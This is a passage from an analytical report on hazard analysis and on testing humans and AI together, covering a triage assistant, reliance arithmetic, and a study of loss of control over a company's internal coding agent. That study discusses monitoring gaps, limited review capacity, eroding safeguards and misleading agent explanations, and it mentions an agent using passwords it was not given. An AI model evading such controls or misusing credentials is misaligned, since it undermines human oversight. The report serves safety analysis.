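| Resource | The people and materials it needs | The triage nurse and a working screen |
| Control | What guides it | The triage guideline and the assistant's suggestion |
| Time | Any time limit | Within 15 minutes of arrival |

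The next step is to examine *variability*, meaning how much each function's output changes in precision or timing. For example, a receptionist with a long queue types "chest pain" instead of "chest pain since lunch, spreading to the jaw". An ambulance crew may have taken the readings half an hour earlier. The nurse may spend two minutes on a patient, or 20 seconds.

Finally, the analyst follows the *couplings*, the places where the output of one function becomes an aspect of another. Here they connect shortcuts that are each usually harmless. The assistant receives the brief complaint and the old readings and suggests category 4, which is reasonable given that information. The nurse has 20 seconds and accepts the suggestion, and nobody finds time to re-check the patient.

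A crowded department makes all these shortcuts likelier at once. Suppose that on nine evenings out of ten, a brief complaint, old readings and a skipped re-check each affect one patient in 20. On the tenth evening, when the department is crowded, each affects one in two. Averaged over all evenings, each shortcut affects 9.5% of patients. If they were unrelated, all three would affect the same patient about once in 1,200 cases ($0.095^3 \approx 0.0009$). But because crowding drives all three, the true share is

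$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.0126$$

or about one patient in 80. FRAM analysts don't usually calculate such figures, but this is the kind of combination they are looking for.

Clay-Williams and colleagues tried the method on two draft guidelines for intensive care. At a Danish hospital, staff from the intensive care unit and a medical ward spent an hour and a half with a facilitator modelling how they would transfer patients. Much of the plan depended on a doctor and a nurse from each department meeting at short notice. When the staff saw this in the model, they decided that the meeting was unrealistic and looked for another solution. They also found that nothing in the plan served its main purpose, which was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move. Modelling an Australian plan for managing beds showed that it had no step for telling surgeons when intensive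 care had spare capacity. It is useful to correct such gaps before a guideline takes effect, but finding them is not evidence that fewer patients will be harmed.

FRAM also depends on what people will tell the analyst about how they really work. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultant recalls intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave an urgent drug without a prescription when no doctor was available. The consultant saw a way to build the practice safely into a new system, but the nurses were uneasy about mentioning it to managers because they expected them to ban it.

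### What a test of the assistant would have listed

The hospital could instead test the assistant on past records, including some with missing or garbled notes. The table compares the likely results with those of the two analyses. Strictly speaking, the entries are all ways that one hazard, an urgent patient waiting too long, could occur.

| What could go wrong | Test of the assistant alone | STPA and FRAM | Where the problem lies |
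|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a heart attack with unusual symptoms a low priority | Found, with a rate | Only as "the suggestion is wrong" | Assistant |
| It rates patients who speak little English too low | Found, if the records identify them | Only as "the suggestion is wrong" | Assistant |
| Its suggestion changes when notes are short or misspelt | Found, with a rate | Found | Assistant and reception |
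| A patient gets worse while the screen shows the first rating | Not found | **New** | Nurse and assistant |
| The nurse waits for a suggestion before acting on an obvious emergency | Not found | **New** | Nurse and assistant |
| The nurse stops checking patients with a low rating | Not found | **New** | Nurse and assistant |
| The nurse's change does not reach the doctors' list | Not found | **New** | Hospital software |
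| Too many urgent ratings use up the beds | Rate of over-rating only | Found | Department |
| Brief notes, old readings and skipped checks coincide | Not found | **New** | Department |
| The committee never learns that low-rated patients later collapsed | Not found | **New** | Hospital |

Six entries are new only in comparison with a test that leaves out the nurse and the department. An experienced triage nurse, if asked, would probably mention within five minutes the patient who gets worse in the waiting room. An ordinary software test should reveal that the two lists don't match. The hospital would learn more by comparing these analyses with a good clinical safety review.

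The first two rows also show what the test does better. A test on 100,000 records can show that the suggestion is wrong twice as often for women with diabetes, while an analyst working from a diagram could only write that it might be wrong. The test also gives a rate, which matters because the hazard in the first row could easily harm more patients than the six new ones together.

Both analyses miss some of the known risks of working with AI, which *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) groups under six headings. The table covers misplaced trust reasonably well. It omits fading skills and the stress of keeping up with the technology because both analyses described a single evening. An analyst could add a function for keeping triage nurses in practice, but would first have to recognise the need for one.

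### An AI company and its coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a much larger system, an AI company that uses its own coding agent internally. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's software and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic company from public sources, mainly leading developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards, together with Californian and European law. They drew the system boundary around the whole company and assumed that it already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for at least some agents.

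They applied STPA, FRAM and a third method, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), in which analysts read a description of how an organisation intends to run a system and look for controls that lack an owner or feedback. This reading produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The companies had published a good deal about their technical controls and much less about who was in charge of them. For four duties, Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner:

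- keeping the agent's access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model that people have lost confidence in
- reporting incidents to the regulator

They acknowledge that the owners may exist inside the companies without being publicly named. But California law requires the risk assessment, so they expect outsiders to be able to verify who does it.

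Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand a model's use by approving temporary deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to reduce it. This seems overstated, since their table of controls lists the same officer as able to restrict deployment as well as authorise it. The narrower gap is that nobody is named as having the power to pause a model already in use.

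The STPA model had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The analysis identified 22 ways in which seven control actions could be unsafe. From these, a language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which a second copy of the model grouped into roughly 30 types. In the worked example, the safety team stops an agent after it has already done damage. This can happen even if nothing breaks, because the team may see the problem and then wait for approval, or the alert may sit in a queue.

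The FRAM model had six functions:

| Function | Who carries it out | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Instructions range from precise to terse, and approvals from careful to automatic |
| Write and run code | Agent | Code ranges from sound to subtly wrong, and explanations from accurate to misleading |
| Accept changes into the company's code | Automatic checks and a human reviewer | Review ranges from thorough to cursory |
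| Monitor the agent | Automatic monitors and human analysts | Warnings may be wrong, or arrive too late |
| Provide computers and networks | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team and management | Stable during one task, but drifting over months |

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a change has the code, the agent's explanation and the developer's endorsement, but may have no warning from the monitors, because monitoring happens after the agent's session ends. Carlucci and colleagues worry that even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation alongside the code will confirm what the agent intended rather than judge the code independently.

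Review capacity is also limited. Carlucci and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that people review roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week. If a company ran 3,000 agent sessions a week, 30 would be 1% of them, or 0.1% if use grew tenfold. The small share does no harm as long as the automatic filter keeps picking the right 30. If the filter began picking the wrong ones, the analysts would still have 30 summaries to read every week and might not notice.

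Safeguards can also weaken gradually. Over several months, staff might remove an alert that has never caught anything, grant a few exceptions to the permission rules, and keep the same review rules while the number of changes doubles. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and too many alerts, so they weaken several safeguards at once, as a crowded evening does in the emergency department. A gap can also appear suddenly if the company upgrades the model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. And as the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, people increasingly judge its new work against its own earlier work.

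All this is plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of it happens. FRAM is a method for studying how work is actually done, and they worked only from published accounts of how it is supposed to be done. They also had to drop the method's usual assumption that technology varies little, but they kept its assumption that everyone and everything in the system is trying to do the job. The four patterns they describe don't require an agent that works against its safeguards, and FRAM isn't suited to analysing one. A company worried that its agent might do this has to test the agent for it.

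Carlucci and colleagues write that none of their findings would have come from testing the model alone. That is almost true by definition, since testing a model cannot reveal an overloaded reviewer or a duty that nobody owns. The analysis would be more impressive if it had found something an experienced security manager had missed, but only a company that opened its records could show that. The researchers did not rank their findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would have required the companies' data.

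### How good are the lists?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison of STPA with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They say that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA identified the cause. The field needs blind tests like these, but the handbook gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details.

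Other researchers' results are more mixed. Teikari, in a review for the Finnish research institute VTT, reports that STPA has revealed faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favors STPA over functional hazard analysis. Sulaman and colleagues, however, applied FMEA to a car system that warns the driver of a likely crash and then brakes, and found results similar to those of their earlier STPA of the same system. They used a version of FMEA adapted for software, which covers faulty communication between components as well as broken components, so the gap between old and new methods may be narrower than Leveson and Thomas imply. Their earlier study, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, called the effort "moderate", which is also a less favorable assessment than the handbook's.

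A longer list of hazards isn't necessarily more reliable (an analyst would produce the same list again) or more valid (the list matches the real risks). Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, measured reliability and validity for STPA and two other systems methods. Analysts using STPA listed the most risks, but both measures were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. Salmon and colleagues, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, count the lack of such evidence among the field's long-standing problems.

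A comparison of two other methods shows most clearly how much a list can miss. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. On one day, two matched groups of five staff examined the same tasks. One group used structured brainstorming and listed 61 risks, while the other used an FMEA adapted for healthcare and listed 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other, and none of the 12 that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match.

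Potts and colleagues estimated the total with a technique that ecologists use to count fish. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ risks, of which $m$ are the same, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{61 \times 72}{23} \approx 190$$

where partial matches count as half. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so some 80 would be on neither. The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, and if some are obvious to everybody, the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

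It also can't count risks outside the boundary of the analysis. Earlier investigations and interviews at the service had found that the most serious problems arose when patients moved between it and other services, such as their family doctors. Neither group found many of these problems, because their task diagram covered only the work that the service directly controlled. Leveson and Thomas recommend roughly this boundary, drawn around the parts that the designers have some control over. That is sensible for deciding what to fix, but the London results suggest that it can leave out places where patients come to harm. A hospital could follow the advice and also keep a separate list of problems that it would need other organisations to solve.

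Different analysts also find different hazards, whatever method they use. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and agreed on only a few of the risks. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They describe this as normal for qualitative methods, which let others inspect an analyst's judgements but don't remove them. That is reasonable, but it means a company shouldn't treat one team's list as the definitive list of its system's hazards.

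Combining several analysts' lists helps. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that one of the methods Hulme and colleagues tested reached high validity when they pooled the participants' results. If each analyst finds 40% of the risks independently of the others, three together will find $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%. The combined list will also include each analyst's false alarms, which someone has to review.

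The time these analyses take varies widely. The Danish clinicians needed an hour and a half. The FMEA in London took five people six hours, without the usual step of mapping the process first, and nine of the ten participants in the two workshops thought they needed more time. For an automated insulin system, Rismani and colleagues' lead author met researchers every month for eight months. For the sepsis tool, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. That takes much less time, but seems a thin basis for predicting how a clinician will respond to a warning at four in the morning.

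Few studies compare the hazards an analysis predicts with what later goes wrong. Potts and colleagues compared their lists with problems the service already knew about and found little overlap. A hospital could seal its list of predicted hazards before installing the triage assistant and, after a year, ask an outsider how many of the incidents and near misses were on it. It should do the same with a list from a test of the assistant and with one that two triage nurses wrote informally. If the nurses' list does as well as the analysts', the hospital could save a lot of money by skipping the formal analysis in future.

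The evidence so far gives a fairly good reason to include people in a hazard analysis, but only a weak reason to limit the analysis to one person and one AI. Only three of the six new entries in the triage table concern the nurse and the assistant, and those are the ones that a better screen or a trial with nurses might fix. The other three are problems for the department or the hospital. In the AI company, a developer and an agent could work together perfectly while nobody was responsible for keeping the access policy up to date, and studying the two of them more closely would not reveal that gap.

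## Why testing the parts does not predict the whole

A hospital with a good list of hazards still doesn't know whether its triage nurses will make better decisions with the assistant than without it. It could test the assistant on old records, test the nurses on the same records, and try to work out the answer from the two scores. The case against doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The decision to install an AI system should depend on what happens when people use it.
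2. What happens depends on the person and the AI together.
3. Nobody can calculate how the two will do together from how each does alone.
4. So someone has to test them together.

The first premise is almost obviously true for the hospital, which wants fewer patients to come to harm. It is less true for the developer, because some of a developer's decisions depend only on a fact about the model, such as whether a coding agent uses passwords it finds but was not given.

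The second premise holds when a person can still change the result before it matters, so it fails for an agent that works while its owner is asleep. It is also incomplete when the result depends on people outside the pair. For example, a nurse and an assistant may rank every patient correctly on an evening when the hospital has no beds. The argument therefore covers many AI assistants, but not every AI system.

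Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the third premise, which simple arithmetic can prove.

### The same two scores, different results

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a person working alone gets 800. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no likelier to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong, the cases divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
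|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final choice. Assume that the person keeps a correct answer when the AI agrees, and that nobody finds the right answer when both are wrong. The result then depends on the 260 cases in which only one of them is right. Let $s$ be the share of the 180 in which the person drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, and $r$ the share of the 80 in which the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice. (This $s$ is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula for the ward.) The number the pair gets right is

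$$720 + 180s + 80r$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $r = 0.3$, the pair gets 906 right, slightly more than the AI alone. With $r = 0.2$ it gets 898, slightly fewer. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can predict the pair's result. The scores place that result between 720 and 980 if the errors are known to be independent, and between 700 and 1,000 otherwise.

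The scores can still show that a pair would fall short. If the AI got only 500 cases right, the best possible result for the pair under the same assumptions would be 900. A hospital that needed 950 correct could reject the AI without a trial.

The pair beats the AI alone when the person corrects more of its errors than they reject of its correct answers. With independent errors, that means

$$\frac{r}{1-s} > \frac{A/(1-A)}{P/(1-P)}$$

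where $A$ and $P$ are the shares of cases that the AI and the person get right alone. In the example the right-hand side is $9/4 = 2.25$. Someone who rejects 10% of the AI's correct advice therefore has to resist more than 22.5% of its wrong advice to be worth having.

Now suppose the supplier improves the AI until it gets 950 cases right. Both are right in 760 cases, only the AI in 190 and only the person in 40. The AI is now so rarely wrong that the person stops looking for its mistakes, and $r$ falls to 0 while $s$ stays at 0.9. The pair gets $760 + 171 = 931$ right, up from 906. A hospital that counted only correct decisions would see this improvement but miss that the person, who used to catch 24 of the AI's 100 errors, now catches none of its 50. The pair also does worse than the AI alone, because the person rejects some correct advice and corrects no errors.

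This is a pessimistic case, since someone who rejects some correct advice would normally reject some wrong advice too. If the person accepted everything, the pair would match the AI's 950. Either way, the person would not catch the extra errors if the AI got worse. If the hospital buys new monitors and the AI's score drops to 700, the pair gets 686 right with $s = 0.9$ and $r = 0$, far fewer than the 800 the person would get alone. With the same $s$ and $r = 0.3$, the pair would get 758.

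One example of two human–AI pairs with the same separate scores but different joint results is enough to prove the third premise, even if the assumptions behind it are unrealistic. But those assumptions matter to anyone who wants to use the formula. Besides independent errors, it assumes that every mistake is equally bad, that people who know advice is coming think as hard about their first answer as they would without it, and that the AI does equally well whoever is using it.

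### Measuring reliance

Researchers call $s$ *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and $r$ *relative self-reliance* (RSR). Schemmer and colleagues defined both in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Both measures include only cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, so easy questions alone don't raise either. Ideally both are 100%, but someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

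Chanda and colleagues' experiment gives enough detail to check the formula against real decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians who treat skin conditions answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their mind. The published counts imply this division of the 736 decisions:

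| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 473 | 171 |
| CORA wrong | 48 | 44 |

The physicians adopted CORA's correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases, a RAIR of 64.3%, and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48, an RSR of 64.6%. The formula predicts $473 + 110 + 31 = 614$ correct final answers. The physicians gave 608, apparently because in six cases they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given.

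So the formula works well once someone has measured how people use the advice. But it would have been a mistake to assume that people's errors were independent of the AI's. The person and the AI were wrong together 44 times, and independent errors would have produced only about 27 such cases. The overlap was presumably larger because some questions were hard for everyone.

With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its errors but failed to take its correct advice 61 times.

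A hospital can rely on a single measurement of RAIR and RSR for later calculations only if the rates stay constant, and Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that they may depend on what is on the screen. The physicians also rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time but resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases. When they thought none did, they adopted correct advice 34.0% of the time and resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases.

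Those last numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. No group saw the answers without citations. Still, it seems quite likely that a supplier could affect how often physicians catch errors by redesigning the display, without changing the model that a benchmark tests.

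### Two decision makers in series

The physicians looked at every question, but a nurse who covers three wards may look closely at a patient only when an alarm sounds. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this arrangement, which they had seen in factories, cockpits and power plants. They treated the alarm and the person as two decision makers in series. The machine decides whether something is wrong. If it sounds an alarm, the person weighs it with their own reading of the data and decides what to do.

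Their analysis used signal detection theory, which separates two properties of a detector. *Sensitivity* is how well it distinguishes patients who are deteriorating from those who aren't. The *threshold* is how much evidence it needs before it sounds an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more deteriorating patients but also produces more false alarms, and it doesn't change sensitivity.

How much an alarm tells the nurse also depends on the base rate, the share of patients who are deteriorating. Suppose that 1% are, and that the alarm sounds for 90% of them and for 5% of everyone else. The share of alarms that are true is

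$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

Of every 20 alarms, 17 are false. On a ward where 10% of patients are deteriorating, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be true. A nurse who moved from the second ward to the first and didn't adjust would waste a lot of time on false alarms, and a nurse who moved from the first to the second might ignore patients who needed help.

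Woods concluded from this analysis that a person should use the machine's output as evidence, "rather than as an offered solution to be accepted or rejected". On the first ward, an alarm multiplies the odds that a patient is deteriorating by $0.9/0.05 = 18$, from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. If the patient also looks grey, and that sign is ten times as common in deteriorating patients, the odds rise to 180 to 99, or a probability of about 65%. This assumes that the alarm and the nurse aren't both responding to the same thing. If the patient is sitting up and eating lunch, the nurse can reasonably finish what they are doing first.

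Woods also reported that the pair could do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's threshold, the person's workload and how the person monitored. An invented example shows how these factors interact. One detector with three possible thresholds monitors 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are deteriorating. Staff check alarms in no particular order, and a proper check always reveals whether the patient is deteriorating.

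| Threshold | Alarms | Share true | Ill patients found with time for 200 checks | With time for 600 | With time for 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (98% of ill patients, 20% of others) | 2,078 | 5% | 9 | 28 | **98** |
| Middle (90% and 5%) | 585 | 15% | 31 | **90** | 90 |
| High (73% and 1%) | 172 | 42% | **73** | 73 | 73 |

Sensitivity is the same in every row, and each threshold is the best choice for a different level of staffing. A supplier that set the threshold low to miss as few patients as possible would get the best results in a test of the detector and the worst on an understaffed ward. In this example, the hospital doesn't strictly need a trial with nurses, because it could calculate the result if it knew how many alarms its staff could check. But that number depends on conditions on the ward at night, and neither the detector's score nor a test of how well nurses diagnose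 patients includes it.

### How often do people and AI beat both?

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Woods asked for it in 1985. Many experiments test only for what researchers call *augmentation*, which means that people do better with AI than without it and is easier to achieve. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but no better than CORA did alone.

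This is the usual pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, pairs performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' $g$, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

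The average hides a large difference. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
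| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation fits this. If errors were independent and $s$ and $r$ were equal, both would have been about 0.60 for the reviews and 0.86 for the birds, compared with 0.50 for people who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI.

These results are also the best objection to the third premise, because they show that knowing whether the person or the AI scores better alone helps predict, on average, whether the pair will beat both. A hospital with no other information should use those separate scores. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only some of the variation, so the average result is a weak basis for a decision about one emergency department.

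Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the analysis. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. Human–AI pairs still did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$, interval $-0.52$ to $-0.18$). Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduces that second gap to $-0.20$.

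The second result rests on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten measured the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its models are probably well behind the current ones. The authors checked the agents' work on small samples, and they warn that the agents may have missed papers or misread designs. But the new set of studies hardly overlaps with the old one, and the same errors are unlikely to have produced the same pattern twice.

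Better models alone probably would not change this pattern. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the person 80% of the time, the threshold in the inequality above is $99/4 = 24.75$. Even a person who rejected all the wrong advice would have to accept about 96% of the correct advice to break even.

### When the user changes what the AI can do

In the arithmetic, the AI's score stayed at 900 regardless of who was using it. That is reasonable if the AI reads the case from a file, but much less so if the user has to describe the case.

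In a trial, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked (404 Media, *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, 2026). The participants had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which, according to Reuters (2026), ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed.

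When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition 94.9% of the time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They were no better than the comparison group at deciding what to do. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, they were worse than that group at identifying relevant conditions, and Bean and colleagues attributed the problem partly to incomplete exchanges of information and partly to people's difficulty using the models' suggestions.

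If the models had given participants the right answer 94.9% of the time, participants could have adopted it in at most 36% of those cases. It seems more likely that the models often failed to give it because participants had left out symptoms such as a stiff neck. Woods's computer consultant also left the user to gather the data, and tests on written scenarios omit this step.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might be more forthcoming. The three models are also old, and a newer one may be better at asking about the stiff neck, which could close much of the gap. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

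Developers could test for part of this problem using the model alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. These tests would be cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people, and a model that failed them would probably serve its users poorly. Even if a model passed, its users might not answer its questions or believe what it told them.

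Medical training doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, also described in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Physicians who used CORA gained 12 percentage points, but the baseline was answering with no resources.

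### A result that went out of date

A trial that the evaluator METR ran in early 2025 shows why people and AI should be tested together and how quickly the results can become outdated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI was saving them time.

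METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). AI may therefore have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up within a year, though both intervals include no effect.

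METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true saving was probably larger. It was also hard to time people who ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited.

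Neither experiment measured an AI working alone, so they can't show complementarity, but they do weaken the step from the third premise to the conclusion. If a trial takes a year and people then change their tools and habits, its precise result may describe a human–AI pair that no longer exists. A quick test of the new model might be more useful, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement of what developers will achieve.

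Asking people how much AI helps them is quicker still. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong earlier developers' estimates had been. These answers are poor evidence of how much faster current tools make people, though the speedup may well be large.

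### If the AI does better alone, why keep the person?

If a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two working alone, and the AI is increasingly the better one, a hospital might conclude that it should remove the person rather than test the pair.

Microsoft's results with its diagnostic system MAI-DxO make this harder to dismiss. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A panel of 21 doctors got 19.9% right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

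Those figures compare the AI with the doctors, but they don't measure how well a doctor would do using MAI-DxO. If their errors were independent, the pair could score anywhere from 17% to 88%. To beat the AI alone, even a doctor who rejected all of its wrong advice would have to accept about 96% of its correct advice.

But the score for doctors "alone" depends on what they can use, and these doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. Hospital doctors seldom work that way, and a doctor with a textbook is already a joint cognitive system. Suppose that doctors with their usual resources would get half the cases right. A doctor who rejected 10% of the AI's correct advice would then have to reject about 57% of its wrong advice to improve on the AI alone. Physicians in the CORA experiment rejected 65% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more than a third of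 the correct advice. At that rate, even rejecting all the wrong advice would not be enough to improve on the AI alone.

The objection is right when the person corrects almost none of the AI's errors and rejects some of its good advice, because keeping them there for reassurance then harms patients. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that, on the measures the researchers chose, using the better of the two alone would have beaten the average pair. But a hospital can learn whether this applies to it only by measuring the pair, or at least how its staff respond to the advice, since physicians who behaved like the people identifying birds would be worth keeping.

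Counting correct answers also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the first example, with $s = 0.9$ and $r = 0.2$, the person corrects 16 of the AI's errors and adds 18 by rejecting correct advice. The pair scores lower than the AI alone, but it does less harm if the corrected errors would have been, on average, at least 13% more harmful than the added ones. That could easily be the case if the AI's worst errors are absurd ones that anyone would notice, but it may not be if the person catches absurd errors that would have done no damage and misses the plausible ones.

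A hospital can also keep the person and change what they do. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its advice and a person then made the final decision. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are unusual:

| | Routine (800) | Unusual (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 784 | 116 | 900 |
| Person alone | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| AI takes the routine cases, person the unusual ones | 784 | 160 | 944 |

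The split beats the 906 that the pair managed when the person reviewed everything, and it gives the person only a fifth as many cases. It works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are unusual and if the person is still better at those cases, which may not remain true. There is little evidence for such splits. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis tried one, and their small average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

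Finally, removing one person usually leaves someone else to act on the AI's output. If the hospital took away the triage nurse, the patient would describe the chest pain to a screen, read the category it gave and decide whether to wait or go home. The patient and the AI would then be a pair much like the ones in Bean and colleagues' trial.

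## How to test people and AI together

A hospital that wants to test its nurses with an AI first has to choose the patients. A random sample would include very few of the most important ones, those for whom the AI's prediction is badly misleading. If they make up 2% of patients, a sample of 50 will include about one, and the hospital will learn almost nothing about what nurses do when the AI is wrong.

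*Joint Activity Testing* deals with this by selecting cases deliberately. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe the method in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). For the ward's risk score, it would go roughly like this:

1. Run the score on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. Choose some for whom the prediction was good, some for whom it was middling and some for whom it was badly wrong.
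2. Have nurses assess these patients with the score and without it.
3. Compare the two sets of assessments separately at each level of AI performance.
4. Report the whole range of results, from the largest gain to the largest loss, instead of one average.

### The nurse experiment

Most of the group's tests have 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). For an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care patients as if monitoring them remotely. A display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. What the AI added to it varied across four conditions:

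- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they were more concerned about the patients who had become emergencies and less concerned about the others.

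Participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. For example, if they rated emergencies 7 and other patients 3 without AI, a 100% loss would mean that a misleading prediction moved their rating four points in the wrong direction. They would then rate an emergency 3, the same as a non-emergency patient.

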